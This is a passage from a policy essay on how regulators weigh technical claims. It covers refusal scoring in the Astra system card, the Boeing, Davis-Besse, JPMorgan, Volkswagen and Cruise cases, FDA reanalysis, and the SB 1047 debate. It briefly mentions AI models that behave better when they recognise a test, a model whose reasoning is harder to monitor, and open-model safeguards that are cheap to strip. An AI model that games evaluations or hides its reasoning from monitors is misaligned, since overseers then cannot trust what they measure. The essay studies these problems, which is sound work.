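OpenAI concluded that, as a precaution, it should treat Astra as High. It might have done so if Astra had crossed the threshold on two tests, but it doesn't explain how many would be enough, so a reader can't tell whether the scoring rule made a difference. Setting the thresholds involves similar choices. Astra fell short on published protocols because OpenAI set that threshold at the 80th-percentile expert's level, and a threshold at the average expert's level might have given a different result.

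If refusals count as successes, a model that refused every question would score 100%, which is a valid but useless upper bound. Astra refused noticeably more than earlier models on some tests, so its adjusted scores rose sharply, and OpenAI attributes most of the rise to safety training. *GPT 6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, also describes the few large jumps as likely artifacts of the adjustment. So a rule that is cautious for deciding on safeguards can mislead someone who wants to know how fast models are improving. Jeffrey would advise publishing both scores, as OpenAI did, and letting each reader use the one that suits their decision.

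SecureBio, which tested Astra for OpenAI, leaves refused questions out of its scores. This is neutral only if the model would have done as well on the questions it refused as on the ones it answered. If it refuses the most hazardous questions and those are also the hardest, the scores overstate the model's ability.

A better measurement could remove much of the choice about how to score refusals. For its next threshold, Critical, OpenAI tested a "helpful-only" version of Astra, which it had not trained to refuse. Running that version on the four High tests would show directly how many of the refused questions the model could answer. The substitution is imperfect because the different training may also affect ability. On one protein test the helpful-only version scored 0.35 and the ordinary one 0.40, and OpenAI reported the higher figure. Still, an overseer who treated refusal scoring purely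 as a question of values would have missed a useful experiment.

### Policy choices presented as science

OpenAI disclosed its scoring rule, but many organisations either have reasons to hide such choices or don't notice them. The law professor Wendy Wagner found both problems in American chemical regulation. In *The Science Charade in Toxic Risk Regulation* (1995), she argues that agencies exaggerated the role of science in their standards to avoid responsibility for the underlying policy decisions.

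She illustrates how easily this can happen with a hypothetical limit on formaldehyde in drinking water. An agency wants the concentration that gives people a one-in-a-million risk of cancer, and works through a series of questions:

1. Should it count all the tumours in the test animals, or only the malignant ones? Science gives little guidance, so this is largely a policy choice.
2. How many tumours do high doses cause? An experiment can answer this.
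3. Which curve should it use to predict the effect of low doses? Science suggests several plausible curves, and policy decides between them.
4. How much more sensitive are people than the animals? Regulators have often assumed a hundred times, as a precaution.
5. How much water does an adult drink in a day? Surveys can answer this.
6. How much of the chemical does the body absorb? Science again suggests several models, and someone has to pick one.

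The agency ends up with a single number that looks scientific. For saccharin, the choice of curve alone changed the estimated risk from one death per billion people to 1,200 cancer cases per million, more than a millionfold difference.

Agencies had good reason to present such numbers as science, because courts were more likely to defer to them on science than on policy. In 1979 the Environmental Protection Agency justified its ozone standard with 15 pages of science, although the science supported a wide range of standards. The agency's head, Douglas Costle, later conceded that the choice "was a value judgment" (Conrad, 2003, *The Reverse Science Charade*, citing Wagner's article).

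Some officials did this unintentionally by giving the whole job to agency scientists, who either kept looking for answers that science couldn't provide or filled the gaps with their own values. By 1987, agencies had issued fewer than 15% of the standards they needed under the laws that called for a scientific basis, and Wagner blames the charade for part of the delay.

When Congress commissioned a plan for a national AI research facility in 2020, it required the task force's 12 leaders to be technical experts. Mittelsteadt (2023), in *The Crisis of Technical Deference in AI Policy*, thinks the main question was economic: whether the cost of computing really kept researchers out of the field. The task force's 104-page report devoted two paragraphs to the underlying problem and most of the rest to how to build and run the facility.

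Wagner's work suggests that recognizing a value choice can require technical depth. Anyone may have an opinion on whether to prefer false alarms or missed dangers, but noticing that a test contains such a choice often takes scientific training. To an outsider, the question of which curve fits low doses looks like any other scientific question. Wagner wanted the law to require agencies to separate their science from their policy, and courts to check that they had done so accurately.

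### A public list of choices

Maria Federica Martino Lena proposes in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (November 2026) that the AI Office keep a public list of the steps in a model's life at which developers have to make value choices, from identifying risks to monitoring the model after release. Developers would disclose what they decided at each step and the principles behind it. The Office would not prescribe these decisions, but it could compare companies, identify consistent outliers, and challenge them.

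Her first example is refusal scoring. She considers OpenAI's rule defensible but objects that the system card does not distinguish it from a technical decision. This is a little harsh, since an attentive reader can tell from the word "conservative" which way the rule leans and can undo it using the unadjusted scores. But OpenAI does not explain why it considers one error worse than the other, and a reader who took "upper bound" for standard practice would not think to ask. Her other examples are OpenAI's decision to release Astra although its reasoning had become harder to monitor, and Anthropic's decision not to give the UK's AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before release.

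The proposal has a good precedent. The Red Book's committee listed dozens of points at which chemical assessors had to go beyond the evidence, and Wagner reprinted the list in her article. But twelve years after the committee published it, she still found agencies presenting their policy choices as science in virtually every rule on toxic substances. A list may change little if nobody has to act on it. Developers could answer every item with a sentence about balancing safety and benefit, and the Office would need the authority and the will to reject those answers.

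Writing the list may also require technical experience. Martino Lena found her three examples in public documents, but other choices may be visible only to people who have run such tests, as Wagner would expect. The AI Office would need those people to write the list and to update it whenever testing methods changed. Once they had written an entry, officials without their training could use it for every developer.

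Conrad's article suggests the opposite danger, a "reverse science charade" in which someone exaggerates the limits of science so that a decision looks like pure policy. He wrote as a lawyer for the American Chemistry Council, whose members had an interest in challenging precautionary assumptions, but his argument doesn't depend on that. Wagner had treated the choice of a low-dose curve as beyond science. Conrad argued that by 2003 researchers could model how a chemical moves through the body and measure which genes it switched on, and so replace some of the old assumptions with evidence. An AI developer could likewise label refusal scoring a value choice and never run the helpful-only version. The AI Office could guard against this by asking, for each item, what experiment would narrow the choice and whether the developer has run it.

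Length could also be a problem. If a single biology test contains five or six such choices, a full system card may contain hundreds, most of which won't change the conclusion. The Office could require developers to recalculate their results with a reasonable alternative to each choice and report only the choices that change the conclusion. For Astra's four High tests, an official would then see only one entry on scoring refusals, for the tacit knowledge test, and could ignore the scoring rule on the other three.

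## How were regulators of other technologies misled?

Wagner found agencies exaggerating their own science, but companies can also mislead the agencies that oversee them. Frontier AI laws are too new to have much of a record, so the best evidence of how this happens comes from older industries. In each of five well-documented cases, a regulator relied on a company's account that was wrong or badly incomplete. The regulator may have lacked the technical depth to see the error, the facts that would have exposed it, or the will to act on what it knew. The difference matters because hiring engineers won't help an agency that never receives the facts.

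### Boeing: a new system described as an old one

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both times, a faulty sensor set off MCAS, software that automatically pushed the plane's nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, a surface at the tail. MCAS relied on only one of the plane's two sensors for the angle of the oncoming air. Boeing had added the software because the MAX's larger engines sat higher and farther forward than those on earlier 737s, which changed how the plane handled when its nose was pitched up steeply.

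Boeing told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about MCAS but presented it as an addition to an existing system called Speed Trim. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, traces this to a meeting in 2013. A Boeing employee warned in a summary of the meeting that if the company emphasized that MCAS was new, "there may be greater certification and training impact". Those at the meeting agreed to use the name MCAS within the company and describe it to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim. A Boeing employee authorized to do certification work on the FAA's behalf approved the plan.

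Boeing's description of MCAS as part of the Speed Trim system was especially effective framing because it was technically accurate. But MCAS moved the stabilizer faster and had a different purpose, to change how the control column felt to the pilot. Boeing says it did not hide MCAS and often told regulators it was new, and the committee's staff accept that some documents called it new. Even so, the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA did not look at MCAS closely, because Boeing had presented it as a modification that would activate only in limited conditions.

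As first designed, MCAS could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees, and only at high speed. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the MAX handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. About three hours after the program's leaders approved the change, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked an FAA official for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The official, who did not know about the redesign, agreed. The committee's staff could not establish whether the pilot knew about it.

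The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, found that Boeing had not updated its certification plans and some of its safety documents to describe the expansion of MCAS. FAA staff could not have learned which signals MCAS used, or how far it could move the stabilizer, from the documents Boeing submitted. Boeing says it told the FAA about the wider operating range many times, and that FAA staff saw the new version working on test flights. Both accounts could be true, because watching a system work normally doesn't show what it will do when a sensor fails.

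Boeing's safety case also assumed that a pilot would respond correctly to a malfunction within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabilizer 0.27 degrees a second, so in four seconds it would have moved it about 1.1 degrees, which Boeing thought a pilot could overcome. After ten seconds, the redesigned version would have reached its full 2.5 degrees. In a simulator in 2012, one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an earlier version and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing repeated this finding in internal documents for years but never gave it to the FAA, because no rule specifically required it to. MCAS could also activate again after the pilot corrected it, and it did so more than 20 times on the first flight that crashed.

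An official with no engineering training could have understood the word "catastrophic", or seen that 2.5 is more than 0.6. Either would have been a reason to call in a specialist. Seeing why the four-second assumption was weak took technical depth. The assumption came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know that a fault is coming, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support it. The reviewers believe that if FAA specialists had known the details of MCAS, they would probably have required an issue paper, a formal document on how an unusual feature should meet the rules. That would probably have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, the surface a pilot uses to raise the nose. The MAX had 88 issue papers, but none specifically about MCAS.

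The FAA had also delegated much of the review through which it could have found out. By November 2016, it had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans to Boeing. It first kept the approval of two safety analyses related to MCAS, but handed both to Boeing in the last few months before it certified the plane. The reviewers don't object to delegation itself, but they conclude that the FAA office overseeing Boeing may have had too few specialists on the project, and that some of its engineers had limited experience of key technical aspects.

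Boeing had many engineers, and some noticed the danger. In December 2015, one asked whether MCAS was vulnerable if one sensor failed. Yet the chief project engineer, who approved the design, told the committee's staff that he had not known MCAS relied on a single sensor.

### Davis-Besse: a photograph nobody acted on

In March 2002 the operator of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a large cavity in the lid of the reactor vessel. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the acid had eaten through 165 mm of carbon steel at that spot, leaving only 6.35 mm of stainless steel lining. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, ranks this as the most serious safety issue at an American commercial nuclear plant since the Three Mile Island accident of 1979.

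The cause was fairly simple. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) explains that the reactor's cooling water contains boric acid. If the metal tubes that pass through the lid crack, water can seep out and evaporate, leaving acid that can corrode the steel.

In August 2001 the NRC asked operators what they had done to look for such cracks. The plant's operator, FirstEnergy, presented its past inspections as adequate, although acid deposits had kept its staff from seeing parts of the lid. In a 2006 agreement with federal prosecutors, the company's nuclear subsidiary paid $28 million and admitted that employees had knowingly made false statements to the NRC.

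The company's answers were also easier for the NRC to accept because it already thought such severe corrosion was unlikely. According to *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*, a brochure on the lessons of the case, the industry had reached this conclusion in 1993, reasoning that operators would notice a leak first, and the NRC had agreed. Specialists made this judgment, but its reliability depended on the quality of the inspections. Nuclear Engineering International reports that an NRC team later found that the corrosion had been visible since at least 1998 and that the company had not properly removed the deposits.

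The NRC had evidence of this before the cavity was found. During a refuelling shutdown in 2000, the company showed the NRC's resident inspector at the plant a photograph of rust and boric acid on the lid, which GAO reproduces in its report. GAO found that the NRC's inspectors there did not know such signs could point to a serious problem, so they did not fully pass them on to colleagues who might have recognised it. The NRC itself came to regard its work during that shutdown as an "institutional failure" (Bell, 2004, *Agency Response to the Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry*). A lay reader could have described the photograph accurately, but would have needed knowledge of corrosion to see why it was alarming.

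Separately, the NRC may have lacked the will to act. In late 2001 its staff drafted an order that would have closed the plant for inspection by the end of the year. FirstEnergy wanted to keep the plant running until a shutdown planned for the end of March. NIRS, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, recounts that the NRC shelved the order and let the plant run until 16 February. The NRC's Inspector General concluded that staff had allowed the delay largely out of concern for the company's finances, according to ENR's *NRC Chairman Blasts IG Report on Ohio Nuclear Plant*.

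The NRC's commissioners rejected most of the Inspector General's five findings. Meserve (2003), writing as the agency's chairman in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel*, said that one was partly correct and the others were "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". GAO later criticised the decision on different grounds. It found that the NRC's risk estimate was too low, and that even this estimate was above the level the agency generally accepted. The NRC (2004) complained that a draft of the audit lacked balance.

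When the NRC agreed to the delay, its staff knew that the tubes might be cracked but did not know about the cavity. Deciding whether six more weeks of electricity were worth the risk of cracked tubes was a value choice, and the staff made it with false information about the inspections. Cleaning and inspecting the lid would have settled the facts.

### JPMorgan: a model that halved the risk

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers repay their debts. The bank's Chief Investment Office made the trades, and *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes how the office's risk figures misled people inside and outside the bank.

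The main figure was value at risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose on a bad day. At the level JPMorgan used, losses should exceed the estimate on about one trading day in twenty. In January 2012 the office's trades pushed the whole bank over its $125 million limit for several days. The bank temporarily raised the limit to $140 million, and at the end of the month the office switched to a new model. The office's value at risk immediately fell from $132 million to $66 million. Yet its portfolio grew from a net $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion three months later.

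The bank presented the new model as more accurate. It told its main regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), about the breaches and the expected drop in the figure, and the OCC did not challenge the change. Between January and April, the bank's investment office breached its risk limits more than 330 times. Many of these breaches appeared in the bank's routine reports to the OCC, but the OCC did not follow them up.

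JPMorgan's own investigation, published in January 2013, found that the model ran on spreadsheets into which staff copied data by hand. One formula was supposed to divide the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but divided by their sum instead. A rise from 2% to 3% should have come out as 40% (1 ÷ 2.5), but came out as 20% (1 ÷ 5). The sum of two numbers is twice their average, so the error halved every such change and made the market look calmer than it was.

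Finding that error required access to the spreadsheet and someone who could follow the formula, but suspecting the model required neither. A risk figure had halved just when the bank most needed it to, while the portfolio was growing. Collins and Evans would use the term "discrimination" for noticing that a claim is suspiciously convenient. An examiner could then have asked the bank to report the results of both models for a few months. When JPMorgan returned to the old model in May, its average risk figure for the first quarter rose from $67 million to $129 million.

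The OCC also lacked some facts, because the bank had left important data about the portfolio out of its regular reports and traders had understated their losses. But the OCC had about 65 examiners working at JPMorgan, and the breach reports alone gave them enough reason to demand the missing information.

### Volkswagen: cars that recognised the test

Regulators approved new diesel cars largely on the basis of laboratory tests, in which the car runs on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds. Volkswagen's cars passed. They did so because their software could recognise a test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the speed and how long the engine had been running, as the US Environmental Protection Agency explained in its notice of violation in September 2015. The software then turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted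 amount of nitrogen oxides. (AI models that behave better when they recognise a test create a similar problem, but Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software to do this.)

The regulators had competent engineers and accurate instruments. Their laboratory measurements were right, but they wrongly inferred that the cars would perform similarly on the road. More experts running the same test would have got the same result.

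The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, exposed the difference by paying engineers at West Virginia University to measure emissions from moving cars with portable equipment. In 2014 they reported that a Volkswagen Jetta had exceeded the limit by 15 to 35 times and a Volkswagen Passat by 5 to 20 times. A BMW mostly stayed within the limit. This showed that a diesel could meet the standard on real roads, so the portable equipment and the driving conditions were unlikely to explain the Volkswagen results.

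Measuring the emissions required specialists, but anyone could have suggested testing the cars outside the laboratory. Volkswagen blamed the high readings on technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and recalled cars for a software update. California's regulators tested the updated cars and found that emissions were still too high. Volkswagen admitted what it had done only after American regulators threatened not to approve its diesels for the following year.

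European authorities had similar evidence earlier. In 2011 the European Commission's research centre published road tests in which diesel cars far exceeded emissions limits. Many officials attributed the gap to weaknesses in the laboratory test. They were partly right, since other manufacturers' cars also polluted more on the road than in the laboratory. Europe had the measurements and the engineers to investigate further, but a European Parliament inquiry found in 2017 that no authority in the EU had searched for illegal software before the American case.

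### Cruise: the missing twenty feet

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise staff met several government agencies the next day. The staff had a video showing the dragging and meant to let it "speak for itself", according to the report the law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote for Cruise in January 2024. In some meetings a poor internet connection interrupted the video, and nobody from Cruise told the officials what they had missed. More than 100 employees already knew about the dragging. The law firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, not a plan to deceive them.

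California's Department of Motor Vehicles gave a harsher account when it suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October. It said Cruise had shown it only the part of the video up to the first stop, and that the department had learned about the rest from another agency. Cruise insisted that it had played the whole video. Cruise paid the law firm, so the firm is not a neutral judge of this, but according to both accounts, Cruise did not explain the dragging to the department at the meeting.

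Cruise also left it out of written reports to the federal road safety regulator and agreed in 2024 to pay a $1.5 million penalty. The company later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report.

An official with no engineering knowledge could have exposed the omission by asking what the car did between hitting the woman and its final stop. Engineers were needed to explain why the car moved again, and they found that its software had mistaken the collision for a side impact. But officials could not ask for that explanation until they knew the car had moved again.

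### Would more experts have prevented these failures?

The five cases differ in what the regulator lacked.

| Case | Technical depth | Facts | Will to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing | Needed to see why MCAS was new and dangerous | Simulator result and redesign missing from key documents | FAA delegated the safety analyses |
| Davis-Besse | Needed to recognise the danger in the photograph | Company misreported its inspections | Disputed |
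| JPMorgan | Needed to find the formula error, but not to suspect the model | Some portfolio data missing | OCC did not follow up the breaches |
| Volkswagen | Needed to measure emissions on the road | Company hid the software | Lacking in Europe |
| Cruise | Not needed | Company did not explain the dragging | Regulators acted once they knew |

The Boeing and Davis-Besse cases are the best evidence for hiring more experts. The FAA had very few specialists in how people interact with machines, and one of them might have challenged the four-second assumption. At Davis-Besse, an inspector trained to recognise this kind of corrosion might have stopped it two years earlier.

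Other evidence suggests that the FAA had technical experts but did not listen to them. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure describes two disputes at the agency unrelated to MCAS. In one, over how well the MAX's rudder cable was protected if an engine broke apart, managers sided with Boeing against 18 FAA officials, 13 of them technical experts. In the other, FAA specialists refused to let Boeing remove copper foil that helped protect the 787's wings from lightning. Boeing appealed, and managers reversed the decision a week later. Boeing had already built about 40 sets of wings without the foil, and one FAA official thought it had done so to pressure the agency. Managers are entitled to overrule specialists, and sometimes they should, but when they are determined to do so, an objection from one more expert is unlikely to change the result.

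Neither view fits all five cases. Each regulator lacked some important fact, so more experts working from the same documents might well have missed the same things. Cruise's regulators needed no experts to discover the dragging. British courts also lacked important facts in the Post Office Horizon cases, and convicted innocent people without being told about known faults in the accounting software. But the photograph at Davis-Besse shows that supplying the facts is not always enough, because someone has to understand them.

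The inquiries also make the errors look easier to catch than they were, because investigators already knew which system had failed when they began. The House committee's staff received about 600,000 pages and could search them for MCAS, whereas an FAA engineer in 2016 had to consider the whole aircraft. Asking what had changed since the last assessment would have been a good question about MCAS, but it would also have produced a long list of harmless changes.

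These cases can't be used to estimate how often regulatory review works, because they were chosen for having failed. The Joint Authorities Technical Review notes that American airlines had only one passenger death in more than ten years, on aircraft certified through much the same process that failed with the MAX. That record doesn't prove the process works, since pilots, mechanics and manufacturers also keep aircraft safe. A fairer test would examine a large set of reviews selected without regard to their outcomes.

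### Statisticians who rerun the analysis

American drug regulation offers something close to this test. A company that wants to sell a new drug normally gives the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its trial plans and the data on individual patients, as well as its own conclusions. The FDA's statisticians rerun the main analyses and try others. They can check whether the company changed its measure of success after seeing the results, left out patients whose results weakened its case, or stopped counting outcomes at a point that favoured the drug.

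Experts can be misled when they see only part of the data, as happened with the painkiller celecoxib. In 2000 the medical journal JAMA published a trial reporting that the drug caused fewer serious stomach problems than older painkillers. The article covered only the first six months of a longer trial, and the journal's expert reviewers had not seen the later data. The FDA's reviewers had the complete results, in which the advantage largely disappeared, and the agency kept a warning about stomach problems on the label.

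*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared the FDA's verdict on each of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with what doctors could read in medical journals.

| | FDA reviews | Medical journals |
|---|---|---|
| Trials a reader could see | 74 | 51 |
| Trials that appeared positive | 38 (51%) | 48 (94%) |

Of the 36 trials that the FDA did not consider positive, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a way that suggested success, and only three were published as negative. A doctor who read every published article carefully would have concluded that the drugs almost always beat a placebo, while the FDA's reviewers could see that the drugs had done so in about half the trials.

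This is better evidence than a collection of scandals because Turner and colleagues included trials regardless of outcome. But they used the FDA's verdicts as the standard, so they could not test whether those verdicts were right. The study also doesn't show how well the FDA handles drugs it rejects, because all 12 drugs had won approval. It does show how far a company's choice of results can mislead even expert readers, and that reviewers who have all the data can avoid being misled this way.

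The FDA's method depends on more than statistical skill. The agency knows about trials that the company would prefer not to disclose, can compare the analysis with a plan written in advance, and can refuse approval if the evidence is poor. It can also ignore its own statisticians. In 2020 an FDA statistician reviewing aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, found that the company had not shown that the drug worked. None of the agency's outside advisers voted to accept the more favourable of the drug's two main trials as primary evidence of effectiveness. The FDA still approved the drug the following year, because it reduced brain deposits that might be linked to the disease.

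## Which claims in the fight over California's SB 1047 were technical?

When California's legislators considered Senate Bill 1047 in 2024, they had no analysis to rerun, as the FDA's statisticians can with a drug company's, because the bill was about AI models that nobody had built yet. They had to choose between the claims of companies, campaigners and famous scientists. Many of these claims sounded technical, but some depended only on the wording of the bill.

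### The bill and the veto

State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024. The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning one of these with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost of more than $10 million.

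SB 1047 would have required a developer, before training such a model, to write a safety protocol and be able to carry out a "full shutdown". The developer could not have released the model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. From 2026, the developer would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year. SB 53, which California passed a year later, mostly requires developers to publish their own rules and follow them, whereas SB 1047 would have prohibited some releases.

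Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill, including Encode Justice and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Meta and Google wrote to lawmakers against it, and more than 130 start-up founders signed a letter warning that its "vague language" could "kill California tech", according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). The Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 and the Assembly 48 to 16. Eight members of Congress urged Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it, and Fortune (2024) reports that Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called it "well-intentioned but ill informed". Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

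### Scientists on both sides

AI experts disagreed about the bill, so legislators could not simply defer to them. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio supported the bill, but LeCun opposed it, as did Andrew Ng, a former leader of Google's AI research group, and Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist.

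In *California's well-intended AI bill will harm the U.S. ecosystem*, Li (2024) argued that developers cannot predict every use of their models, so a law that held them liable for misuse would make them defensive. She thought the shutdown requirement would discourage people from building on open models, whose weights anyone can download, and that students and academics would lose access to the models they study. She also objected that the bill set an "arbitrary threshold" and did nothing about bias or deepfakes. She wanted a different kind of legislation.

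In *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, Bengio (2024) answered that the bill was a "bare minimum". It let developers assess their own risks, applied only to the most expensive models, and mostly turned promises that companies had already made into law. He pointed out that society does not let drug or aircraft makers "grade their own homework". He agreed with Li that federal rules would be better, but did not expect Congress to pass any.

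Li and Bengio disagreed mainly about liability, drafting, business incentives and how much caution is justified, and neither of their essays relies on an experiment. Their research gave them authority on a few points, such as what academics need from open models, but not on how a court would read the bill. Marcus's *Dear Fei-Fei* is more useful because it answers Li's claims using the bill's text, which any legislator's staff could have done.

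Both essays also had connections that a reader might want to know about, though neither connection shows that an argument is wrong. Fortune, which published them, disclosed that Wiener's office had helped arrange Bengio's. In *With Newsom’s Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy*, Lovely complains that neither Fortune nor the members of Congress who cited Li mentioned that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, a leading opponent of the bill, had backed her start-up.

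The table breaks down five of the most repeated claims.

| Claim | Main components | Who could have settled it |
|---|---|---|
| Developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse | Reading of a text | A criminal lawyer |
| The shutdown duty reached copies outside a developer's control | Reading of a text | A court, or the Legislature by amending the bill |
| The bill would end the open release of models | Reading of a text, measurement and inference | Security and biology specialists in part, but nobody could be sure how companies would react |
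| Size thresholds give false security | Inference and value choice | Machine-learning researchers in part |
| The risks were speculative | Measurement, inference and value choice | Specialists for existing models, legislators for how much evidence to require |

### Could developers go to jail?

Y Combinator, which funds start-ups, claimed that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Wiener (2024) quotes this in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* and calls it a scare tactic.

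Y Combinator's claim came from a perjury clause. The 3 July version of the bill required a senior officer to certify each year, "under penalty of perjury", that the company complied, and to describe the critical harms that the model "may reasonably cause or enable". Wiener replied that perjury requires an intentional lie and that "good faith mistakes are not perjury". Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) agrees, since a California prosecutor has to prove that the defendant knew the statement was false. The claim was wrong, and a legislator could have found this out by asking a criminal lawyer.

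Andreessen Horowitz (2024) made a stronger argument in a letter to Wiener. Because officers would have to swear to judgments about risk, they might fear prosecution for leaving out an unlikely disaster. Their lawyers would then advise them to list every conceivable danger, making the certificates less informative. *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, a letter on the education site DeepLearning.AI, adds that even leading researchers disagree about which protections are appropriate.

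An engineer could have confirmed that disagreement, but it doesn't make prison more likely, because it is harder to prove that an officer lied about a risk when less is known about it. The prediction about over-cautious lawyers is more convincing. Andreessen Horowitz cites research on financial reporting in which analysts' decisions got worse as disclosure increased beyond a certain point. Judging whether the same would happen with AI takes some knowledge of companies and their lawyers, but very little knowledge of AI.

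In August the Legislature replaced the criminal penalties with civil ones. Brookings doubts that this changed much in practice, because perjury convictions are rare.

### Did the shutdown duty reach released copies?

Once a developer has released a model's weights, it can't switch off the copies that other people have downloaded. Li warned that the bill's "kill switch" would "devastate the open-source community". Whether it could have done so depended on the definition of a full shutdown, which in July meant stopping any of three things:

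- "The training of a covered model"
- "A covered model"
- "All covered model derivatives controlled by a developer"

In June, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) told open-source users that they could "rest easy". Wiener wrote on 1 July that the duty to be able to shut down a model applied only to models under the developer's control, and that a recent amendment had made this "crystal clear". Andreessen Horowitz answered a month later that the words "controlled by a developer" applied only to derivatives, and that a developer therefore still had to be able to stop a covered model wherever it was running.

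Wiener's reading has good support. The bill counted an unmodified copy of a covered model as a derivative, so a downloaded copy would come under the last item, which had the control condition. But the item before it had no such condition, so the text was not entirely clear, and Brookings calls it ambiguous. A lawyer could have explained the problem without knowing anything about AI.

The Legislature fixed this problem in August by changing the second item to "a covered model controlled by a developer". Li published her essay on 6 August, before this change, so it would be unfair to judge her claim by the final text. But anyone who repeated the claim in September was wrong.

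Andreessen Horowitz also made two claims that required engineering knowledge to judge. It claimed that developers could not know before training whether a model would be covered. This claim is weak because developers plan their computing in advance and can estimate the total. It also warned that hackers could exploit a kill switch. That risk would depend on how the switch worked. A company can turn off its own servers without building anything into the model, but an intruder who gained control of the shutdown system could turn them off too.

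### Would the bill have ended open release?

The ban on unreasonably risky releases could have stopped a company from publishing a model's weights, even without a duty to shut down released copies. Representative Zoe Lofgren, in a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats, predicted that developers would stop releasing open models if the law held them liable for other people's misuse. Mark Lemley, a law professor quoted in Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?*, thought compliance would remain "a significant burden" for those developers even after the amendments.

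Wiener had pointed out in July that no publicly released model had used 10²⁶ operations, so the bill did not affect existing open models. Bengio was more willing to accept limits on future ones. He supports open source but does not see it "as an end in itself", because nobody can withdraw a dangerous model after its release. He and Li therefore agreed that the bill might restrict some open models, but disagreed about whether that would be bad.

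The technical question is how well a released model's safeguards resist removal. Brookings reports that people could remove them from the leading open models of the time in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A developer could not rely on the model's refusals, so the legality of a release would largely have depended on what the model could do without them. Biologists and security specialists could have tested that. The bill exempted harm from a model that gave only information an ordinary person could find elsewhere, but a jury might have found it unreasonable to release one that gave substantial help with a weapon.

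The final text also contains what looks like a drafting mistake, which a reader can find without engineering knowledge. A fine-tuned copy counts as a derivative if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost *more* than $10 million. Under a literal reading, a copy whose safeguards someone had removed for $2.50 was not a derivative. The mistake affects the copies that worried both sides, though a court might have corrected it, and the bill still required the developer to test for risks from later modifications.

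Nobody could have settled in 2024 whether SB 1047 would make Meta and other companies stop releasing models. The claim that it would was a forecast about business decisions, and it was never tested because the bill was vetoed.

### Do size thresholds give false security?

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) wrote that regulating only the largest models "could give the public a false sense of security". He thought smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, while the bill would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large one.

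Wiener had defended the threshold as a clear way to exclude models that, on current evidence, could not cause critical harm. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the amount of compute in the threshold, but the $100 million minimum would have changed only with inflation. The agency therefore could not have extended the law to a dangerous model that cost less than that to train. This limit supports Newsom's objection, and he could have found it by reading the bill.

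Judging how soon small models might become as dangerous as the ones the bill covered took machine-learning expertise, and researchers could only have given Governor Newsom a forecast. His claim that the bill could give the public a false sense of security was about psychology, and he offered no evidence for it. The veto also left small models as unregulated as before. His objection justifies a veto only if a partial law would have made a better one less likely, or if its burdens would have outweighed its benefits.

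Andreessen Horowitz had the opposite worry, that the thresholds would soon catch start-ups. As evidence, it said that at least three existing models were above the 3 × 10²⁵ threshold for fine-tuning. A careful reader could have caught the firm's error. It had counted the models' total training compute, but the threshold applied to the compute used to fine-tune a model that was already covered.

The firm was right that the fine-tuning rule had no minimum cost in July, but reaching the rule's threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations would have cost about $50 million at the rate DeepSeek reported for V3's final training run. Few start-ups would spend that much on modifying someone else's model. The Legislature still added the $10 million minimum in August.

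### Were the risks speculative?

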